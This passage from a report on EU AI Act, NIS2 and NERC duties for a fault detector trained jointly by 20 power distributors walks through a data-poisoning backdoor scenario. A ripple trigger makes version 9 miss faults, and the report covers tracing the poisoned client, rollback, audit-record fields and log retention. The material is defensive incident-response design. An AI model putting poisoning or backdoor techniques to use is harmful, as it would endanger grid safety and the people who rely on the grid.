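*Article 12* is reprinted with the legal definition of a provider, which is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A company can put a system into service by supplying it to a deployer for first use or by starting to use it itself.

Recital 69 of the AI Act mentions training that avoids moving raw data between parties as a way to protect privacy, but no article assigns responsibility for a model that several organisations train this way. The Act has no rules for joint providers equivalent to those in the General Data Protection Regulation for organisations that jointly control personal data.

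Who counts as the provider depends largely on how the distributors release the detector. If they set up a joint company that supplies it under its own name, that company is probably the provider and the distributors are deployers. If one distributor supplies the detector under its own name, that distributor is probably the provider. If all 20 put it into service under their own names, each may be a provider with a full set of duties, including documenting training data that the other 19 will not show it. An outside firm that only runs the coordinator is probably a supplier, unless it also puts its name on the detector.

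Having a single provider is more practical, but that provider needs access to the evidence. Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as amended, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it. This list does not name updates, but a distributor that sends them arguably supplies a component or process. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaches of this duty can now lead to fines.

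The distributors should settle the point in their own contract. The contract could require each member to keep its recordings for an agreed time, sign its updates, answer questions after an incident and take part in retraining. It should also cover members that leave or are expelled, since a hostile distributor has little reason to cooperate voluntarily.

Responsibility can also shift later. A distributor might train the shared detector further on its own recordings, a remedy that worked well in Sievers and colleagues' tests on energy forecasts. If this is a substantial modification and the detector remains high-risk, Article 25 makes that distributor the provider of the modified system. The original provider must still cooperate, which includes sharing documentation, giving access for testing, and disclosing known limitations and failure modes, including the backdoor if it knew about it.

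### Whether a rollback is a "substantial modification"

After a substantial modification, the provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it happens after release, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

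Restoring last quarter's detector is probably not a substantial modification if the provider assessed that version and planned for its return. This is less certain if the grid has changed since the assessment, because the detector may no longer be accurate enough, even with the same parameters.

Training rollback, retraining and methods such as FAUN and FedUP all produce a model that nobody has assessed. Its purpose is the same, but its accuracy and resistance to attack may differ. The definition refers to changes that affect compliance and is not limited to changes for the worse, so the provider may not succeed in arguing that a repair is exempt because it restores compliance.

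The distributors can reduce the uncertainty by describing the recovery procedure in the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The description could name the permitted recovery methods, the tests that a repaired model must pass and the minimum number of participating clients. A promise to "retrain if necessary" would probably be too vague, because an assessor could not tell what the new model must achieve.

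If a new assessment is necessary, the provider of an Annex III infrastructure system carries it out itself under the Act's internal-control procedure, without an outside certifier. The distributors would still need time to test the model and update the documents, and could rely on conventional protection in the meantime.

Detectors that were in service before 2 December 2027 lose their exemption after "significant changes in their designs", a phrase that the European Union does not define. Retraining the same network with 19 members instead of 20 may not change the design, but a new network architecture probably would. The provider should record its reasons for treating a change as significant or not.

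### Correcting the model and reporting the incident

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Switching off a poisoned detector could satisfy the duty to act immediately while the provider retrains the model, which takes longer.

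Article 73 requires the provider to investigate a serious incident without delay. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This affects rollback because overwriting the old model could destroy the evidence. The safest order is to disable the detector, preserve the poisoned model and its logs, notify the authorities and only then begin the repair.

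NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers many operators in energy, water, transport and digital infrastructure, and sets separate incident-reporting deadlines through national law. North American grid operators have their own rule, CIP-008-6, from the standards body NERC.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident in general | 15 days after the provider becomes aware of it |
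| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days after the provider becomes aware or suspects a link |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider becomes aware of it |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours and notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; final report a month after the notification |
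| CIP-008-6 | Reportable cybersecurity incident | 1 hour after the operator identifies it as reportable |
| CIP-008-6 | Attempt to compromise a covered system | End of the next calendar day after the operator identifies it |

Under the AI Act, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the Act's deadlines. It may send an incomplete report first.

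A backdoor that engineers find before anyone uses it is unlikely to be a "serious incident" under the AI Act, which requires actual harm, such as injury or serious damage to property. It could still be reportable under NIS2, which also covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption. The distributors would then have 24 hours to send a warning that mentions any suspicion of malicious action. They are unlikely to have traced the attacker by then, but the final report must describe the incident in detail and give its likely root cause, so the training records would become important within weeks.

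The AI Act and NIS2 reporting duties may also overlap. If other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The distributors should ask their authorities in advance whether NIS2 counts as equivalent for the detector, because asking after an incident could use up most of the two days they have to report it.

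### Grid standards in North America

NERC's mandatory critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards mainly cover the bulk power system of large generators and high-voltage lines. They exclude most local distribution equipment. They could cover a transmission company's fault detector if the detector's failure or misuse would affect the reliable operation of the bulk system within 15 minutes. The exact duties depend on how important the system is to the grid.

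CIP-010-4 requires operators of the more important systems to keep a baseline configuration that includes operating systems, installed software and security patches. They must authorise and document changes to the baseline, and update it within 30 days of completing a change. The standard does not expressly list the parameters of a machine-learning model, and an operator could replace a model file without changing the software around it. It would therefore be prudent to include the model version in the baseline, so that operators document a deployment rollback in the same way as a software change.

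CIP-009-6 requires operators to have recovery plans that describe who does what, how they store backups, and how they check that the backups work. They must test the plans at least once every 15 months. The standard also requires a process for preserving data that could reveal the cause of a cybersecurity incident, without delaying recovery. For a poisoned model, operators can copy the model and logs before restoring an earlier version, since copying takes little time.

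### What CISA and its partners advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners applies to AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. It states that following it is voluntary. It does not mention federated training, and it gives no procedure for returning a model to an earlier version or removing a malicious participant's influence.

Its advice on records mostly covers the system in use. It advises operators to log inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to identify the AI system in the logs separately from people and other machines. This would help investigators tell whether the model or an engineer disconnected a line. Operators should also define a "known good state", or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that they know when to do maintenance or restore from a backup.

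For a fault detector, however, a known good state is hard to establish, because last quarter's version may already contain the backdoor. The guidance recommends adding data poisoning to threat models and testing AI systems outside live operation first, but it does not specify how an operator should verify that a model version is clean.

Operators should also set performance and safety thresholds below which they return to non-AI systems. Incident response plans should cover both malicious activity against an AI system and ordinary failure. The distributors' plans could also state who may suspend training, since switching off the detector at one substation would not stop a malicious client from poisoning the next version.

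CISA also warns that a trained model can retain measurements such as voltage, in statistical form, for longer than the operator would otherwise keep them. This supports treating stored models and updates as sensitive operational data. CISA recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose how they use data and to report signs that an AI system may act improperly. The distributors could impose the same duties on the coordinator and on one another.

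### Logging standards still in preparation

The same agencies say that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and they regard the lack of standards for operational technology as an obstacle. The standards that will support the AI Act's logging duty are also general. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification, while the European prEN 18229-1 relates it to the Act. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 was out for formal comment.

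The official record for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists publication for 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk duties begin. If the EU accepts it as a harmonised standard, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, though they may comply in another way. A related European standard for quality management, EN 18286, is already available, and the British standards body BSI published its edition in July 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*).

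VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. In that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention each trigger logging. Logs should describe errors, failed operations, fallback measures and recovery steps, and the operator should control who can read, write or delete them. The draft does not require a fixed format.

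A deployment rollback fits this scheme well because it is a recovery step in a running system. A training round does not clearly match any of the three triggers, so the distributors could follow the draft closely and still have no record of who sent which update, unless they defined each round as a separate event.

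## What a usable audit record contains

No standard yet specifies what to record about a round of federated training, so the distributors have to design the record themselves. AESIA advises organisations to decide why they need a record before choosing its fields. For the fault detector, the main readers are control-room operators and regulators, neither of whom can get the answers they need from 160 GB of updates. An operator needs to know within minutes which version is running, whether to trust it and what to run instead. A regulator needs to establish months later what happened, who knew about it and whether the response was sound.

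### What operators and regulators need

An operator has no time to search a log during a storm. CISA and ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre warn that erroneous AI alarms add to operators' mental load, and suggest showing AI monitoring on the screens control rooms already use. For the fault detector, one line showing the version, its status and the approved fallback would be enough. The status could be "normal", "confirm by other means" or "do not use". Any operator should be able to downgrade the status immediately, but only the person who approves new versions should be able to restore it.

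Regulators need a record of decisions as well as technical events. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) observes that after a failure, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live, who approved it or why someone changed it. The evidence is scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes a single log that also contains approvals and waivers, which are temporary permissions to depart from a normal control. If someone approved a detector with poor results on rural lines because the storm season was about to start, the regulator would want to know who accepted that risk, on what evidence and until when.

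Missing records hampered the inquiry into the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, though that inquiry was not about AI. An expert panel conducted it for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not determine the cause of some early generator trips because the fault recordings were missing or empty. The owners all said they had no such data. Some clocks were also too poorly synchronised for the panel to establish the exact order of events. ENTSO-E (2026) recommends closer data exchange among the companies that run the power system.

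A small clock error could also lead an inquiry to blame the wrong version of the fault detector. Suppose the coordinator logs a switch from version 8 to version 9 at 02:10, and a substation logs a missed fault at 02:12. Version 9 appears to have missed it, but if the substation's clock is three minutes fast, the fault happened at 02:09, while version 8 was running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* recommends one trusted time source for all systems, with timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time and ideally accurate to the millisecond.

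### The fields of the record

The fields below combine ideas from the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, official guidance, the traceability criteria of Süwer and colleagues, and the survey *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. No published source prescribes them. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* examines how much of the training investigators can observe, how precisely they can attribute a fault, what evidence they need and whom they have to trust.

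| Field | Question | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Version number and hash | Is this exactly the file that the group approved? | Control rooms, members, regulator |
| Parent version | Which other versions could contain the same poison? | Control rooms, members, regulator |
| Training run, rounds and dates | When could someone have altered the model? | Members, investigators, regulator |
| Participants in each round, with hashes of their updates | Who could have altered it? | Investigators and regulator by name; other members by code |
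| Aggregation rule, settings and discarded updates | Which contributions reached the model? | Members, investigators, regulator |
| Validation results | What did testers check, and where did the model do badly? | Control rooms in summary; members and regulator in full |
| Approver, conditions and waivers | Who accepted the risk, and for what use? | Members, regulator |
| Where each version is in service, with start and end times | Which substations are affected? | Each control room for its own sites; incident team and regulator for all |
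| Status and approved fallback | Can I trust it, and what do I run instead? | Control rooms, incident team |
| Incident entries | Who noticed what, when, and whom did they tell? | Affected members, investigators, regulator |
| Reason for any exclusion or rollback, with the accused member's reply | Was the response justified? | Accused member, investigators, regulator; other members in summary |

The run number links the entries for one training session. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act's logging rules, recommends using one to reconstruct how a model was produced.

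Replacing names with codes gives members only limited privacy. The central record in FL-Net, the hospital platform from Süwer and colleagues, lists the number of approved patients at each hospital under a random code. But the distributors know one another, so they might easily match a code with 8,000 recordings beside it to a company. Other members should therefore see only a broad range for the size of each contribution.

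Regulators will not always need the updates themselves. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company publish a signed reference to an entry in its private log, with a hash and a few harmless details. An inspector in another country could then confirm that the entry exists and has not changed, and request the contents only if necessary. They also propose logging every export of evidence so members can find out who has inspected their records.

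Collecting the service list may be harder than collecting the training fields. ASD's ACSC says many operational technology devices have too little memory or processing power for detailed logging, and suggests generating logs from the messages they already send. If the detector's messages include its version number, a central server could compile the list without extra work by the substation.

### From a missed fault to the final report

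Suppose the group releases a new detector every quarter, each trained further from the previous one, and version 9 runs in 400 substations. A resident reports a fallen power line that the detector has classed as healthy. The operator reads the status line in the audit record, switches that substation to conventional protection and downgrades version 9 to "do not use". Without an approved fallback in the record, the operator would have to improvise. An older-looking file on a local server might be version 9 under another name, which the operator could tell only from its hash. If the detector was there to catch faults that conventional relays miss, the fallback entry should also name a substitute, such as extra line patrols.

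The incident team then uses the service list to find where else version 9 is running, and can find locally retrained copies by their parent version. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators to list the components that rely on an AI system. A program that schedules repair crews, for example, could treat the lack of output from a switched-off detector as "no fault". Without the service list, the team would have to telephone 20 companies during a storm and rely on each one to know which version it was running.

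Before anyone installs another version, the team copies the poisoned model, the recording of the missed fault and the logs, and suspends automatic deletion. It also records who received and assessed the report, and when. Several legal deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, and without these entries the provider could not show that it met them.

By morning, the group wants to know whether version 8 would be safer than conventional protection alone. Engineers copy the ripple from the missed fault onto 100 other fault recordings and run versions 8 and 9 on them. Version 9 misses 93 of the faults, while version 8 misses four, the same number it misses without the ripple. The group puts version 8 back into service, noting that engineers have ruled out only this trigger. If the coordinator had overwritten version 8, or nobody could find its original test results, the substations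 would have to rely on conventional protection until the repair was complete.

Tracing requires the models from each round, the list of participants and their signed updates. With these records, a tool such as FLForensics points to distributor 12 from round 120 onwards. With only the finished model, investigators could not narrow suspicion to one member. The coordinator stops accepting distributor 12's updates but does not expel it yet.

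Distributor 12 receives its scores, the hashes of the disputed updates and a fixed period in which to reply, say five working days. It compares the hashes with its own log and confirms that its server sent the updates. It then finds that an intruder logged in to that server shortly before round 120. The group therefore records the reason for the exclusion as "compromised server", not "malicious member", and sets conditions for readmission. If the entry said only "excluded", a regulator could not judge whether the group had been fair, and nobody would know when to readmit the distributor. Someone other than the coordinator should make this decision, because the poisoning might have come from the coordinator's own server.

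For the training rollback, the coordinator loads the checkpoint from round 119 and finishes the run with 19 distributors. The result is version 9.1, whose parent is that checkpoint, not version 9. If staff recorded version 9 as the parent, a later search for descendants of the poisoned model would include the repaired one. The coordinator also needs the original aggregation rule and settings. If it changed them by accident, nobody could tell whether a difference in accuracy came from the missing distributor or the new settings.

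Each member tests version 9.1 on its own recordings, with and without variations of the ripple, and the approver signs the hash of the tested file. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems could require an approval in the log before any deployment. The distributors' installation software could enforce this by rejecting files whose hash has no approval. Without this check, someone could approve version 9.1 and then install version 9 by mistake.

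Version 9.1 might go from the test bench to ten substations, then to 100 and finally to all 400, with conventional protection in place throughout. Substations would run different versions for several weeks. If a detector missed another fault during that time and the service list did not show when each substation changed versions, the group could not tell whether the repair had failed or the substation was still running version 8.

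The final report to the regulator can consist largely of extracts from the record. Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their cause. The log would prove that distributor 12's updates came before the missed fault. Evidence that they caused it would come from the trace and the tests of version 9.1, which the coordinator built without those updates.

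Investigators can also attach genuine evidence to the wrong incident. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) measures whether audit reports written by language models rely on internal evidence from another case. A person could make the same mistake with a trace of version 8's training, so every extract should include the version's hash and the incident number.

### How long to keep the records

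Now suppose an engineer discovers the backdoor 14 months after an intruder poisons the detector. If the group deletes logs after six months, its oldest entries date from eight months after the attack. Engineers can still study the poisoned model, but they have no record of the rounds in which it was poisoned, so they cannot trace the attacker or identify a clean checkpoint. The group would have to retrain from scratch with all 20 distributors, including the one whose server the intruder controls.

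ASD's ACSC warns that discovering an ordinary computer intrusion can take up to 18 months and that default log retention periods are often too short. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intrusion investigated by the security company Mandiant in 2025 lasted 14 days before discovery. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders using one kind of malware stayed for nearly 400 days, far longer than the 90 days that logs are usually kept. Someone who plants a backdoor in a grid model is probably more like a patient spy than a typical criminal.

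The training records should therefore outlast a version and all its descendants by another 18 months. But if every version continues from the previous one, the line never ends and the records can never be deleted. The group could end each line by training a new model from scratch once a year. The oldest updates would then be about two and a half years old when deleted, and at 640 GB a year the archive would hold about 1.6 TB.

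The compact record is so small that storage is no reason to delete it. Even at a kilobyte per update, the 4,000 entries from a training run take 4 MB, and ten years of quarterly runs take 160 MB. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping some logs in "hot" storage, where staff can search them immediately, and others in cheaper "cold" storage. The compact record belongs in hot storage and the encrypted updates in cold. ASD's ACSC also warns that many systems overwrite old logs when they run out of space, so a written retention period does not protect the logs unless someone monitors disk space.

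An attacker may also delete the history. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now routinely attack backups to prevent recovery, and recommends storage that nobody can alter and that is separate from the company's normal login system. Checkpoints and stored updates need the same protection, because an intruder who poisoned the detector and then erased these records would leave the group little choice but to retrain from scratch.

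### What a drill can measure

There is little evidence on how people use records like these. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* leaves it to future research to determine which evidence auditors, regulators and incident responders find useful. In the closest study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), four practitioners from e-commerce reviewed audit records and described what evidence they would need before acting on them. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate their audit trail with two invented incidents, at a bank and a health system, but do not test it with investigators.

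Control rooms have even less experience. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in the control rooms of transmission companies as "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first such tools in use, offers operators alternative plans for relieving grid congestion. In shipping, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) reports a survey of professionals about a collision-avoidance assistant. They valued its support for decisions but worried about unreliable AI, overreliance and loss of expertise. Neither paper shows that an operator could find the right fallback at night, so the distributors would have to test that in a drill.

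A drill to test the audit record could start by measuring how long it takes to identify affected sites. An organiser announces the hash of a model version, and the incident team lists every substation that runs it or one of its descendants. The organiser should record missed substations as well as the time taken, because a team that lists 390 of 400 affected substations in ten minutes still leaves ten exposed.

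The group should measure two times to restore service, one until a safe fallback is running and one until the repaired detector returns. If the fallback is running after five minutes, the group can take several weeks to repair the detector carefully. The drill should include a full shift without the detector, because CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when it fails.

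A tester from outside the coordinator's team can measure the share of versions that the group can reproduce by recombining the stored updates of past versions and comparing the final hashes. Reading the updates from one run takes about 13 minutes at 200 MB per second, so the tester could probably check several years of versions in a day. If 10 of 12 versions match, the share is 83%, and the group should find out what is missing from the other two before it needs them. This test covers only the coordinator's calculations, not whether the distributors could repeat their own training.

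The number of honest clients wrongly excluded is the hardest to measure. On a separate copy of the system, the drill can include runs with and without an attacker, as in the proposed test on operators' own data, but here every accused distributor can also reply. Suppose tracing implicates 12 honest distributors across ten drills and the replies clear nine. The group has wrongly excluded three, but it has also learned that the right of reply prevented most of the mistakes. Even ten drills may be enough to reveal a faulty procedure.

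Finally, a reviewer from outside the group could act as the regulator. The reviewer would have to work out from the record alone what happened, who knew and whether the response was sound. The organiser could slip in a trace from a different version to test whether the reviewer notices that the hashes don't match.
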